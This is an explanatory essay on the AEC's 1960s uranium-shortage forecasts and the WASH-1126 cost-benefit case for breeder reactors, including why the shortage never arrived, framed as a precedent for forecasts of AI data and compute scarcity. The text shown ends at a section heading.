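# The 1960s uranium-shortage forecasts behind breeder reactors, and what their failure implies for forecasts of AI data and compute scarcity

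## What is a breeder reactor, and why was uranium thought scarce?

A breeder reactor makes more fissile fuel than it consumes. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, forecast that cheap uranium would run short, and it used the forecast to justify an expensive programme to develop breeders. The shortage did not occur, and no country has made breeders competitive with ordinary reactors. Similar forecasts are now common in artificial intelligence, where some analysts expect developers to run short of text or computing power for training models. A scarcity forecast of this kind projects that, by some date, demand for an input will exceed the supply available at an acceptable price.

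### How a reactor can make fuel

Reactors get their heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When an atom of a fissile material absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms and keep a chain reaction going. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is fissile. The other 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, 2010). But uranium-238 can become fuel. If it absorbs a neutron, it turns into uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into fissile plutonium-239.

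In ordinary nuclear power stations, a few spare neutrons also convert uranium-238 into plutonium, but they make too little to replace the uranium-235 that the reactor burns. The standard design, the light-water reactor, uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. Its fuel is uranium enriched to four or five per cent uranium-235.

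For each fissile atom that a breeder reactor uses up, one neutron has to continue the chain reaction and another has to turn an atom of uranium-238 into a replacement fissile atom. The coolant and the structure also absorb some neutrons, so the stock of fuel grows only if more than two remain after those losses. Fast neutrons make this easier because splitting plutonium-239 with them releases more new neutrons than any other combination of neutron speed and fissile isotope. Breeder designers therefore avoided water, whose hydrogen slows neutrons, and mostly chose liquid sodium as the coolant. The core is more than 20 per cent fissile material, usually plutonium, and most of the rest is uranium-238. A "blanket" of more uranium surrounds the core and catches the neutrons that leak out. A chemical plant then has to separate the new plutonium so that operators can use it in fresh fuel for the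 same reactor or another one.

According to Cochran and his co-authors, breeding could raise the fission energy from a kilogram of uranium about a hundredfold. In Decouple's *Renewable Nuclear* (2024), a podcast interview, the nuclear engineer Nick Touran said that present reactors use about 1 per cent of the energy in mined uranium and that a breeder system with recycling would use about 90 per cent. A utility that gets a hundred times the energy from each kilogram can pay a hundred times the price for it and still spend the same on uranium per kilowatt-hour, so very poor ore can become worth mining.

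### Reserves, resources and backstops

Estimates of how much uranium exists depend on whether they count reserves or resources. Reserves are known deposits that miners could extract at a stated cost with present methods. Resources include reserves and also material that geologists think exists or that miners could extract only at higher cost. Miners sell uranium as an oxide, U3O8, priced in dollars per pound.

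Suppose a company has drilled two orebodies, one holding 1,000 tons that it can mine for $20 a pound and another holding 3,000 tons that would cost $35 a pound. At a price of $25, its reserves are 1,000 tons. If the price rises to $40, its reserves grow to 4,000 tons without any new discovery. World totals also depend on price. The World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium* lists 5.93 million tonnes that countries had identified at the start of 2023 at a cost of up to $130 a kilogram (about $50 a pound of U3O8), and 7.94 million tonnes at up to $260. Doubling the cost limit adds about a third to the total, using the same geological surveys. These totals are broader than reserves because they include some ore that geologists have only inferred.

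The association is the nuclear industry's trade body and has an interest in uranium being seen as plentiful, but its account of why reserves look small is ordinary resource economics. Exploration costs money, so companies have little reason to locate and measure ore that they will not sell for decades. The association gives copper as an example. In the 1970s, world copper reserves covered about 30 years of production. By 1994 production had roughly doubled, and reserves still covered about 30 years. Dividing the 1970s reserves by the rate of use would therefore have given a badly wrong date of exhaustion.

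Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, defined a backstop technology as a set of processes that can meet demand and has "a virtually infinite resource base". A backstop may be very expensive, but it limits how far the price of a scarce resource can rise as cheap supplies run down, because buyers will switch once the resource costs more than the substitute. Nordhaus's main example was the breeder. He estimated that the world's recoverable uranium-238 held nearly 140 times the energy of its uranium-235, and that electric cars running on breeder power had fuel for about 100 million years, compared with perhaps seventy years for cars running on the fuels then economical to recover.

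He showed how a backstop sets prices with a deliberately simple case. Petroleum costs nothing to extract, but only R units of it exist, and people use D units a year. The backstop is a nuclear plant that supplies the same energy at a price B, without limit. People burn the petroleum first and switch after T = R/D years. At the moment of the switch petroleum sells for B, since nobody would pay more. Before then its owners will leave some in the ground only if its price rises as fast as money earning interest at the rate r. Counting back from the switch, today's price is

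B × e^(−rT)

and all of it is a scarcity premium, because extraction is free. With interest at 10 per cent and a switch 23 years away, the premium is a tenth of B. If the resource turns out to be twice as large, or demand half as large, the switch moves out to 46 years and the premium falls to a hundredth of B. An error of a factor of two in either estimate has changed the answer by a factor of ten. That is the main reason why the amount of uranium in the ground, and the number of reactors that would want it, mattered so much to the case for hurrying the breeder.

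The model also assumes that the backstop works at its stated cost. Nordhaus estimated that electricity from a breeder would cost 10.6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.6 for a light-water reactor, though he classified breeders as existing only as pilot plants at the time. In a later critique, *Backstop technology*, Verbruggen calls the concept a source of inspiration but considers the choice of nuclear power as the backstop unfounded.

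### Where the belief in scarcity came from

The breeder reactor was conceived during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, when uranium really was scarce. In a history of the project's uranium supply, Chenoweth names the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and the Eldorado mine in Canada as the largest available sources in 1942. About 1,200 tons of Congolese ore were already in a warehouse on Staten Island. According to the National Park Service, the mining company had shipped the ore there in 1940, partly to keep it out of German hands.

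On 26 April 1944 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Alvin Weinberg and others met in Chicago to discuss how chain reactions might be used after the war. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, write that it was then unclear whether there was enough uranium even for a significant number of bombs. Fermi wanted a reactor that would use all the uranium, including uranium-238, and he compared designs by the ratio of plutonium made to plutonium destroyed. *Notes on Meeting of April 26, 1944* (1944) gives his estimate for a reactor like those at Hanford, the Manhattan Project's plutonium works, as 0.8 to 0.98, too low to replace its own fuel. A reactor that used heavy water to slow the neutrons reached 0.93 to 1.13. A small plutonium core inside a shell of uranium, with nothing to slow the neutrons, might reach 1.3 or 1.4, though Fermi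 thought it would be hard to cool. Szilard was more hopeful and expected a ratio of 2.

At the next meeting, two days later, the physicist Philip Morrison listed the world's known uranium ore. *Thorium Research in the Manhattan Project Era* (Sorensen, 2013) reprints the notes. Morrison counted about 5,000 tons of uranium each in the United States, the Congo and Canada, at least 3,000 in Russia and about 1,000 in Czechoslovakia, which he rounded to some 20,000 tons "in sight". If only the uranium-235 were used, the American and Canadian ore together could have met the total power consumption of the United States for nine months. Szilard concluded that reactors would have to use the uranium-238 as well. He thought a fast reactor could double its stock of plutonium in four and a half years; Wigner guessed ten to twenty years.

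On those numbers the reasoning was sound. But the 20,000 tons counted only rich ore that had already been found, and Morrison knew it. In the same talk he put the uranium in the earth's crust at 10^14 to 10^15 tons, and he estimated that it might pay to mine rock for its uranium-235 alone at concentrations down to 5 or 10 parts per million, not far above the crustal average. That estimate was generous, because he took his costs from an efficient gold plant, which dug and treated rock for about $7 a ton. A ton of rock at 10 parts per million holds about 0.07 grams of uranium-235, whose heat would have been worth less than two dollars at the coal costs in his own tables. *Notes on Meeting of May 5, 1944* (Ohlinger, 1944) records that a week later he passed on early results from a government survey, which found up to 100 parts per million in a large number of granite bodies and up to 1,000 in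 a few. At 100 parts per million, mining would come close to breaking even. So within ten days of the first meeting, the group that had the argument for the breeder also had a reason to doubt that uranium was scarce.

Official estimates after the war had the same two layers. Groves (1945), the general who had run the Manhattan Project, reported in December that a joint effort by the United States and its allies to control uranium supplies had secured 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing. He also listed large lower-grade deposits in South Africa and Sweden that were fit for early development, and further low-grade deposits on several continents that might matter "if no consideration is given to costs".

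Policymakers relied on the estimates for rich ore. Walter Zinn, a close colleague of Fermi's, had begun designing breeders in detail by the summer of 1944, and by the end of 1945 he had chosen to make plutonium from uranium-238 with fast neutrons. Fermi said that year that the first country to develop a breeder would have "a great competitive advantage in atomic energy". When the new AEC took over the laboratories, Zinn told it that existing ore seemed barely enough for a modest number of weapons, and that power reactors had a future only if they bred their own fuel. Cochran and colleagues recount that the AEC authorised his Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in November 1947. In December 1951 the reactor lit four light bulbs, becoming the first nuclear plant to generate electricity.

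McKelvey, Page and colleagues (1951) estimated in *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*, a confidential US Geological Survey summary, that known American reserves of ore richer than 0.1 per cent contained only 2,800 tons of uranium. Their estimate left out several deposits, including the AEC's own finds on the Colorado Plateau. Shales and phosphate rock, at around 0.01 per cent, contained well over a million tons. The geologists doubted that prospectors could find rich ore faster than 2,000 tons a year, even in the best conditions.

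That turned out to be far too low. The AEC bought the country's uranium at prices meant to encourage prospecting, and prospectors responded. Around the end of 1956, Time reported an AEC announcement that the United States had 60 million tons of proven ore, sixty times the figure for 1948, with two-thirds of it in New Mexico. Even at 0.1 per cent uranium, that is 60,000 tons of metal, three times Morrison's count for the whole world. American mills were on course to produce 10,000 tons of uranium oxide in 1957, more than four times the rate at which the Survey had expected anyone to find the metal.

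The AEC now had more uranium than it wanted. In October 1957 its head of raw materials, Jesse Johnson, told an industry conference that expanding production was "no longer in the interest of the Government", as Time's *Atomic Energy* reported. AEC officials explained in the *Report on the domestic mining and milling problems* (1958) that unlimited buying risked overproduction. But Johnson still saw a long-run problem. According to *Output of Uranium*, a newspaper account of his 1957 speech, he appealed for a "continuing major exploration effort" because nuclear power would need much more ore by 1970 or 1975. The AEC had plenty of uranium for bombs, and utilities had hardly begun to build the power stations it was worried about supplying, so the case for scarcity now depended on projections of future demand. The AEC used such projections to argue for the breeder in its reports of 1962 to 1969.

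### Tokens, training data and compute

Analysts have also forecast shortages of two AI inputs, training data and compute, and companies are spending heavily on ways around them. Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns. Language models read text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word, and developers measure their stocks of text in tokens too. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and developers count training compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The uranium forecast pointed to a shortage that never came and helped start a costly search for a substitute. The question is whether it is a fair precedent for the AI forecasts.

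## How did the 1960s forecasts make the case for the breeder?

During the 1950s the AEC worked on the breeder but did not rush it. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) lists a fast breeder among the five projects in the agency's 1954 reactor programme, but by far the largest was a water-cooled power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The AEC used three documents to argue that the breeder should come first: a report to President Kennedy in 1962, a supplement in 1967 and a cost-benefit analysis in 1969.

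### The 1962 report to Kennedy

Kennedy (1962) asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in March for a study of the role of nuclear power. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, delivered *Civilian Nuclear Power* (AEC, 1962) on 20 November. In his covering letter, he told Kennedy that by 1968 nuclear power should be able to compete in regions where other fuel was expensive. He thought the AEC had concentrated on that goal for too long and should now put more effort into breeders. Only breeders, he wrote, would "really solve the problem of adequate energy supply for future generations". He also admitted that the AEC had not tried to judge how far research might improve the economics of other energy sources.

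The need for breeders depended on how many reactors utilities would build. Alvin Weinberg, who attended the 1944 meeting in Chicago and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled in his 1994 memoir that the 1962 report projected about 700 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, the output of roughly 700 large reactors. *1962 AEC Report to Kennedy on Nuclear Power*, a post on the pro-thorium website Energy from Thorium, reprints the passage. Weinberg added that the figure "seemed at the time quite reasonable", but that the country had 102 gigawatts in 1993.

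Weinberg was writing three decades later, so his number needs checking. The AEC's 1969 study projected that American utilities would build about 645 gigawatts of nuclear plant between 1970 and 1999 without breeders, and about 823 with them. Weinberg's 700 is plausible because it lies between the two, but this doesn't confirm his memory. The AEC raised its forecasts between 1962 and 1969, so the earlier figure might have been lower than 700.

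The other half of the argument was uranium supply. *HTGR Fuel Cycle Assessment Studies* (Stewart, Jaye and Traylor, 1965) reprinted the AEC's estimates for the United States, which included ore that geologists expected but had not found. The AEC estimated about 0.6 million tonnes of uranium at $5 to $10 per pound of U3O8, another 0.5 million at $10 to $30, a further 6.2 million at $30 to $50, and a further 12 million at $50 to $100. Stewart, Jaye and Traylor agreed with the AEC that uranium below $10 would not last fifty years, almost regardless of which reactors utilities built.

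But because there was so much uranium at higher prices, they did not conclude that the country had to save it. They wanted a reactor that would still produce competitive electricity when ore cost $20 or $30 a pound. They had a commercial reason for this view, since they worked for General Atomic, which was developing the high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, a reactor of that kind. Their table also lists an estimated 4,000 million tonnes of uranium from seawater at $11 to $22 a pound. Nobody had shown that it could be extracted at that cost, but they wrote that if it could, this would have important implications for whether fast breeders were necessary. In Nordhaus's terms, seawater would then have been a backstop that competed with the breeder.

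### Why the breeder became urgent

The AEC later said that industry had no urgent reason to concentrate on breeders before the mid-1960s. The breeder effort was scattered among the national laboratories, manufacturers were busy with light-water reactors, and proven uranium "appeared sufficient to meet predicted requirements".

Then utilities began ordering light-water reactors in large numbers. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported that nuclear plants made up more than half of the steam-electric capacity utilities planned in 1966. In the first nine and a half months of 1967 they planned 30 more, totalling about 25 gigawatts. The AEC kept raising its long-range projection. As early as 1965, according to Stewart and colleagues, it had replaced its 1962 growth curve with one that climbed faster before 1990 and levelled off more gradually after 2000.

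The AEC now expected more reactors, which brought the predicted uranium shortage closer even though no one had lowered the estimates of uranium in the ground. An earlier article in Resources had described "a lively debate on the adequacy of uranium resources". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked the agency to update the 1962 report in view of the new orders, the higher forecasts and the latest information on uranium.

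*Civilian Nuclear Power*, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission in February 1967, reaffirmed the agency's 1962 objectives and gave the sodium-cooled fast breeder first priority among civilian reactors. The AEC chose sodium over gas or steam as the coolant because it expected lower costs, manufacturers were interested, and engineers in several countries already had experience with sodium.

The AEC had also become more hopeful about how quickly breeders could multiply their fuel. In 1962 it expected economic breeders to add only 3 or 4 per cent to their stock of fuel each year, at least for some time, which would double the stock in 18 to 23 years. Energy consumption was growing faster, at about 6 per cent a year, so the AEC expected ordinary reactors to make much of the plutonium for new breeders. In the supplement it gave fast breeders a potential doubling time of 8 to 10 years. If designers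 could reach that, breeders could fuel their own expansion even while demand for electricity doubled every 11 or 12 years.

The success of the light-water reactor helped the breeder's case because the reactor was expected to use up the cheap uranium, and its spent fuel would contain the plutonium to start the first breeders. The AEC wrote in 1969 that these developments had given the programme "a sense of urgency which had been lacking up to then".

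### How the 1969 model worked

In April 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published its *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1126. The report came from the agency's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which was also responsible for developing the breeder. WASH-1126 estimated how much less the United States would pay for electricity between 1970 and 2020 if utilities could buy breeders from 1984.

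They used a linear programme, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of limits. Pacific Northwest Laboratory had built the model. It had four types of power station to choose from: fossil-fuelled plants, light-water reactors, high-temperature gas-cooled reactors and breeders. The plan had to meet the forecast demand for electricity at the lowest value of

Σ C(t) / 1.07^(t − 1970)

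where C(t) is all the spending in year t. Dividing by a power of 1.07 discounts future spending at 7 per cent a year, so that $100 spent in 2020 counts as only $3.39 in 1970. The analysts solved the problem once without breeders and once with them. The difference between the two totals was the gross benefit of the breeder. Dividing it by the discounted cost of the government's research gave the benefit/cost ratio, and a programme passes if the ratio is above one.

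The analysts' main forecast was that electricity use would grow by an average of 6.3 per cent a year, a little less than the historical 7 per cent. Their table shows growth slowing to about 4.3 per cent a year after 2000. They expected American generating capacity to rise from 267 gigawatts at the end of 1967 to 523 in 1980, about 1,600 in 2000 and about 3,000 in 2020, although the 2020 figure leaves out hydroelectric plants and plants that run only at peak times.

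The base case kept fossil fuel at 1970 prices. Manufacturers could sell only four large breeders a year at first, then eight, then sixteen, and after six years they could sell as many as were economic. The analysts also assumed that the gas-cooled reactor would succeed, which made the test harder for the breeder. Without breeders, the cheapest plan included 1,731 gas-cooled reactors of one gigawatt each and only 148 light-water reactors.

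The analysis of uranium supply started from the AEC's estimates of January 1968, which the table gives in thousands of short tons (2,000 pounds) of U3O8. "Reasonably assured" ore corresponds to reserves, and "estimated additional" ore is what geologists expected to find in unexplored extensions of known deposits and in areas with similar geology. The last column gives the total of both kinds up to each cost limit.

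| Cost per pound | Reasonably assured | Estimated additional | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 or less | 148 | 280 | 428 |
| $8 to $10 | 162 | 350 | 940 |
| $10 to $15 | 150 | 200 | 1,290 |
| $15 to $30 | 200 | 440 | 1,930 |
| $30 to $50 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 9,930 |
| $50 to $100 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 24,930 |

These estimates included relatively little uranium in the middle of the price range. They listed nearly two million tons at up to $30 a pound, about 640,000 of them between $15 and $30, and another eight million between $30 and $50. If a country used up the first two million tons, the price would rise steeply and then level off for a very long time.

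The analysts turned the estimates into a schedule of prices that rose in steps. The first 300,000 tons cost $7.25 a pound, the next 200,000 cost $9, and the price rose to $11.25 and then $13.75 before the millionth ton. After that it was $17.50, rising by $5 with every 200,000 tons to $37.50. The third million tons cost $42.50 a pound and everything beyond that $50. (Digital copies of the study garble the $13.75 and $27.50 steps, but the even spacing of the others shows what they should be.) Because the price depended on how much uranium the country had already used, forecasting more reactors also meant forecasting more expensive uranium.

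These price steps rose faster than the resource estimates behind them implied. The resource table has 940,000 tons at $10 or less, but in the model uranium already cost $13.75 a pound by the time that much had been used. The model also kept the same price steps for fifty years, though the resource estimates had been growing. The 1968 total at $30 or less was roughly a third higher than the AEC's 1962 total, which was about 1.4 million tons in the same units. The AEC conceded that new discoveries would probably bring prices below these steps, but it expected prices to stay closer to them than to a constant $8. It also left out uranium imports and exports.

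### How much of the benefit came from dear uranium

The case that the AEC considered most probable assumed rising uranium prices and constant fossil fuel prices. In that case, meeting demand for fifty years would cost $214.7 billion without breeders and $205.6 billion with them, both discounted to 1970. Compared with the $2.5 billion cost of breeder research, the $9.1 billion benefit gave a net gain of $6.6 billion and a benefit/cost ratio of 3.6.

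The analysts then repeated the calculation with uranium at a constant $8 a pound. Compared with that case, rising prices had added $10.3 billion to the cost of electricity without breeders but only $3.5 billion with them. In the calculation, breeders avoided most of the increase because the country needed less uranium. It used 2.5 million tons of U3O8 and reached the $42.50 price step without breeders, but used 1.05 million tons and had only just reached the $17.50 step with them.

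If uranium never becomes dearer, that saving of $6.8 billion disappears:

9.1 − (10.3 − 3.5) = 2.3

The study's main results table gives the same answer. At $8 a pound, electricity cost $204.4 billion without breeders and $202.1 billion with them, a difference of $2.3 billion. The research still cost $2.5 billion, so the programme lost $0.2 billion and the ratio fell to 0.9. Three-quarters of the breeder's benefit came from the assumption that uranium prices would rise. (One scan of the table has 208.6 where the base case needs 205.6, but only 205.6 gives the $9.1 billion that the AEC reported.)

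The AEC wrote in its summary that the breeder would bring "substantial benefits" even if uranium stayed at $8, provided the discount rate was below 7 per cent, or was 7 per cent and the breeder arrived in 1980. Its tables support both claims, with a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1 for a 1984 breeder at 5 per cent and 1.8 for a 1980 breeder at 7 per cent. But the AEC was planning for 1984 and had chosen 7 per cent as its standard rate, and under those assumptions the programme did not pay for itself.

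The agency did have reason to doubt that prices would stay constant. With uranium at $8 a pound and no breeders, reactors in the model used almost 5 million tons of U3O8 by 2020, but the AEC's geologists expected only 428,000 tons at that price. Unless demand turned out far lower, miners would have had to find more than eleven times as much cheap uranium as the geologists expected.

The AEC also tried a schedule halfway between $8 and the staircase, and this result was much better for the breeder. The benefit was no lower than under the full staircase, and with an early breeder it was about 6 per cent higher. The case for the breeder could therefore hold despite a large error in the price of uranium. But the halfway schedule still reached about $25 a pound, three times the starting price, after two million tons, so the test did not show how small a rise would have been enough.

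### Four conditions

Milton Shaw, who directed the division, warned in the preface that four things would greatly reduce the benefits: an industry unable to build all the nuclear plants expected of it, a long delay to the breeder, discount rates above 8 or 9 per cent, and more cheap uranium than estimated. He thought readers should pay most attention to how the benefits changed with the assumptions. The next table changes one assumption in the base case at a time and gives the Atomic Energy Commission's figures for benefits and research costs, in billions of discounted dollars.

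| Change from the base case | Benefit | Research cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Demand grows 4.8 per cent a year | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Breeder arrives in 1990 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Breeder arrives in 1994 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Discount rate of 5 per cent | 22.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Discount rate of 10 per cent | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Discount rate of 12.5 per cent | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
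| Uranium stays at $8 a pound | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The study has no case in which the nuclear industry fails to build enough plants. The closest is its lowest demand forecast, in which demand grows at 4.8 per cent a year. Slower demand weakens the case for the breeder because there are fewer power stations for it to replace and because the country takes longer to use up its cheaper uranium. The programme still passed the cost-benefit test under this forecast.

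The discount rate mattered so much because the savings came late. Under the cheapest plan with breeders, utilities would build about 2,600 of them, more than half between 2010 and 2019, while most of the research money would be spent in the 1970s and 1980s. Without discounting, the benefit was $207 billion. At a discount rate of 7 per cent it was $9.1 billion, and at 12.5 per cent it was $0.4 billion.

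The AEC chose a discount rate of 7 per cent because that was what private utilities paid for capital. Utilities raised 52 per cent of their capital from bonds at 4.23 per cent and 48 per cent from shareholders, who earned 10 per cent. By 1969 interest rates had risen, and the analysts acknowledged that the same calculation would now give 7.92 per cent, but they kept the old rate to finish on schedule. Interpolating between their results at 7 and 10 per cent gives a benefit-cost ratio of roughly 2.5 at the newer rate, so the base case would still have shown benefits well above costs. The analysts also noted that some economists preferred to use returns before tax, which would have raised the rate, and that economists disagreed about the right rate for government research.

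Delay was costly for the same reason. If the breeder arrived ten years late, in 1994, the programme failed even with expensive uranium. The AEC used this to argue for speed. It calculated that postponing the research would save almost nothing, because it would have to wind down the laboratories, keep some of the staff and then rebuild the programme. A two-year delay would raise the discounted research cost by $0.1 billion and cut the benefit by $1.7 billion. A sceptic could read the same figures as a warning, since large engineering programmes often run late for reasons outside the funding agency's control.

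Changing one assumption at a time also understates the danger of several going wrong together. With uranium at $8 and demand growing at 5.8 per cent instead of 6.3, the ratio fell to 0.7. The AEC did not calculate a case with both its lowest demand forecast and constant $8 uranium, although low demand makes cheap uranium more likely, because a country that builds fewer reactors uses up its cheap ore more slowly. Slow growth and cheap uranium were much closer to what followed than the base case was.

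### What the calculation left out

The analysts also assumed that the research would succeed and that a competitive breeder industry would follow, two assumptions missing from Shaw's list. If uranium did become expensive, the programme did not have to be certain to succeed to be worth trying. With a benefit of $9.1 billion and a research cost of $2.5 billion, it needed a little more than a one-in-four chance of success. With uranium at $8, the programme was not worth its cost even if success was certain.

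The AEC also had to guess the price of breeders, because nobody was selling them. It estimated that electricity from a breeder in 1990 would cost 4.1 mills per kilowatt-hour, including 3.2 mills for building the plant and only 0.6 for fuel. Each extra 0.1 mill reduced the benefit by about $1.6 billion. If that rate held, a 10% increase in the cost of breeder electricity would have eliminated nearly all of the $6.6 billion net gain. The construction costs behind the estimate were probably too low, because the data did not yet include inflation up to 1970, higher interest rates or an allowance for contingencies. The AEC expected complete figures to be higher.

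The Atomic Energy Commission counted only its own future research as a cost, leaving out what the government had already spent and what companies would spend. Reactor manufacturers were putting more than $20 million a year into breeders, and about fifty utilities were contributing to their work. One manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, said it was developing a breeder because the supply of low-cost uranium was limited.

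The analysis also left out some benefits. The AEC expected cleaner air, a market for the plutonium from light-water reactors and a use for the stockpile of depleted uranium, the uranium-238 left over from enrichment. It also hoped for exports and a continued lead over the Soviet Union. The analysis ended in 2020, when many of the breeders in the model would have been almost new, with up to thirty years of operation left. This understated the benefit, though each later year's savings would have added little when discounted at 7 per cent.

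Shaw cautioned that the model was at an early stage of development and that past cost-benefit analyses had compared badly with the actual results of reactor programmes. He called the conclusions "reasonably valid indicators" for further work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still relied on them. President Nixon called the fast breeder the country's best hope for economical clean energy and committed the country to demonstrating one by 1980. In an update after that, the AEC wrote that its earlier study had "clearly brought out" the breeder's substantial benefits.

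## Why did the uranium shortage not arrive?

The AEC expected American utilities to build far more reactors than they did, and it counted only American uranium to fuel them. Lower demand alone was enough to prevent a severe shortage before 2020. Uranium from foreign mines, old stockpiles and dismantled weapons also kept the price below its 1968 level for most of the fifty years after 1968.

### How far demand fell short

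The table compares the AEC's main forecast of 1969 with events.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2000, billion kilowatt-hours | 8,000 | 3,800 |
| Electricity generated in 2020, billion kilowatt-hours | 18,500 | 4,000 |
| Total generating capacity in 2000, gigawatts | 1,600 | 810 |
| Nuclear capacity in 2000 without breeders, gigawatts | 645 | 98 |
| Uranium used from 1970 to 2020 without breeders, million short tons of U3O8 | 2.5 | about 1.1 |

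The gap between forecast and actual electricity generation was slightly wider than a direct comparison shows, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left out hydroelectric plants, plants that run only at peak times and plants built before 1970, while the actual totals include them. Generation grew by a little under 2 per cent a year between 1970 and 2020, compared with the 6.3 per cent that the AEC expected. Over fifty years, the expected rate would have multiplied output by 21, rather than by about 2.6. Even the AEC's lowest forecast for 2020, 10,870 billion kilowatt-hours, was more than two and a half times the actual total.

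Nuclear capacity fell even further short of the forecasts. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review December 2018* (2018) gives American nuclear capacity as 7 gigawatts in 1970, 52 in 1980 and 79 in 1985. It then levelled off, at about 98 gigawatts in 2000 and 97 in 2020. Total generating capacity in 2000 was half the forecast, and the nuclear share of it was 12 per cent instead of 40, so slower growth in electricity explains only part of the shortfall. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity became more expensive and customers used less than utilities had planned for. Reactors also took longer to build and cost more than expected, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred that they had ordered. Nuclear power fell short worldwide too. Cochran and colleagues put world nuclear capacity in 2010 at about a tenth of what forecasters had projected in the early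 1970s.

The uranium figure in the last row is an estimate based on later purchases. EIA's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) lists purchases by American utilities that total 964 million pounds of U3O8 (482,000 short tons) from 2003 to 2020, or about 270 tons a year for each gigawatt of capacity. At that rate, the country's nuclear capacity between 1970 and 2002, about 2,300 gigawatt-years (one gigawatt-year is one gigawatt available for one year), would have needed about 620,000 tons. Older reactors used more uranium per kilowatt-hour but ran for fewer hours a year, so the two differences roughly cancel.

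Uranium use was therefore more than two-fifths of what was forecast, although nuclear capacity was less than a sixth of its forecast. This is partly because the AEC's plan without breeders relied on gas-cooled reactors, which need less ore, while utilities built almost only light-water reactors. The total of 1.1 million tons is also close to the 1.05 million the AEC had expected with breeders from 1984, so slow growth saved about as much uranium as breeders were supposed to save.

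### Would the 1968 ore have been enough?

In 1968 the AEC estimated that the United States had 1.29 million tons of U3O8 available at up to $15 a pound, which would have covered the country's actual needs to 2020 without imports. But only 460,000 tons was reasonably assured, and prospectors would have had to find the rest.

If the AEC had forecast demand correctly and changed nothing else in its model, it would have projected uranium reaching the $17.50 price step by 2020 instead of the $42.50 step. The projected price would have roughly doubled from $8 instead of rising more than fivefold.

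The AEC did not obviously underestimate American ore. According to the World Nuclear Association, the United States produced 378,000 tonnes of uranium from 1945 to 2024 and had another 68,000 tonnes in identified deposits recoverable at up to about $50 a pound. Together these equal about 580,000 short tons of U3O8, the unit the AEC used, including everything mined before 1968. Companies might have found more if they had kept looking, but cheap imports gave them little reason to.

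The larger mistake on the supply side was leaving out imports. This was understandable because the AEC was then refusing to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors, to protect domestic mines. The government phased out that restriction starting in 1977. According to EIA, only 7 per cent of the uranium delivered to American utilities in 2025 came from the United States. Canada supplied 32 per cent, Kazakhstan 28 per cent and Australia 15 per cent.

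It is harder to say what would have happened if the AEC had been right about demand. The 2.5 million short tons of U3O8 it forecast contain about 1.9 million tonnes of uranium, well over half of the 3.3 million tonnes that the world mined between 1945 and 2024, and other countries would presumably have been building reactors too. Geologists have since identified enough ore for a programme of that size, but miners would have had to open new mines much faster than they ever did.

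### The shortage of the 1970s

Uranium did run short once, in the 1970s. It sold for about $6 a pound early in the decade, and by 1978 the spot price, which buyers pay for a single prompt delivery, had reached about $43.

Uranium was in surplus because mines outside the United States had expanded to supply weapons programmes that no longer needed them, and the AEC's enrichment policy shut these mines out of the largest civilian market. The surplus led producers from Canada, France, South Africa and Australia, and the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, to form a cartel in 1972. With the support of several governments, they set minimum prices and divided up sales outside the United States.

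Contracted demand then rose sharply. In 1973 the AEC, which sold most of the non-communist world's enrichment, began requiring utilities to sign long-term contracts to deliver fixed amounts of natural uranium many years ahead, so they had to find uranium for reactors they had barely begun to build. That October the Arab oil embargo made nuclear power look more attractive, and Australia's government was holding back new uranium exports while it reconsidered its policy. The spot price rose from around $15 at the end of 1974 to $35 a year later.

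Westinghouse, one of the main reactor manufacturers, had promised utilities uranium at around $10 a pound to help sell its reactors, but had bought only a fraction of what it owed. In September 1975 it announced that it would not deliver. It was short by about 65 million pounds of uranium, and buying that much at $40 a pound would have cost about $2 billion more than its customers were due to pay. The utilities sued, and had to look for replacement uranium in an already tight market. In 1976 campaigners in Australia obtained a mining company's papers, which revealed the cartel, and Westinghouse sued 29 producers, blaming them for the price rise. A federal judge nevertheless ruled in 1978 that Westinghouse had broken its contracts, and the company settled with most of its customers.

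The cartel probably mattered less than Westinghouse argued. Its members had agreed on minimum prices for sales outside the United States, and the market price soon rose well above them. Cochran and colleagues attribute the price peak to the expectation that nuclear power would expand enormously. If they are right, the belief behind the AEC's forecast helped cause the shortage that seemed to confirm it, because utilities were competing for fuel that many of them would never use.

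Uranium was scarce for buyers in 1976 because there were too few mines and mills, but companies could build more. American production of U3O8 rose from 23.2 million pounds in 1975 (EIA, *Annual Energy Review 2011*) to 43.7 million in 1980, the country's historical peak (EIA, *U.S. uranium production lowest since 2005*, 2017).

### How the shortage became a glut

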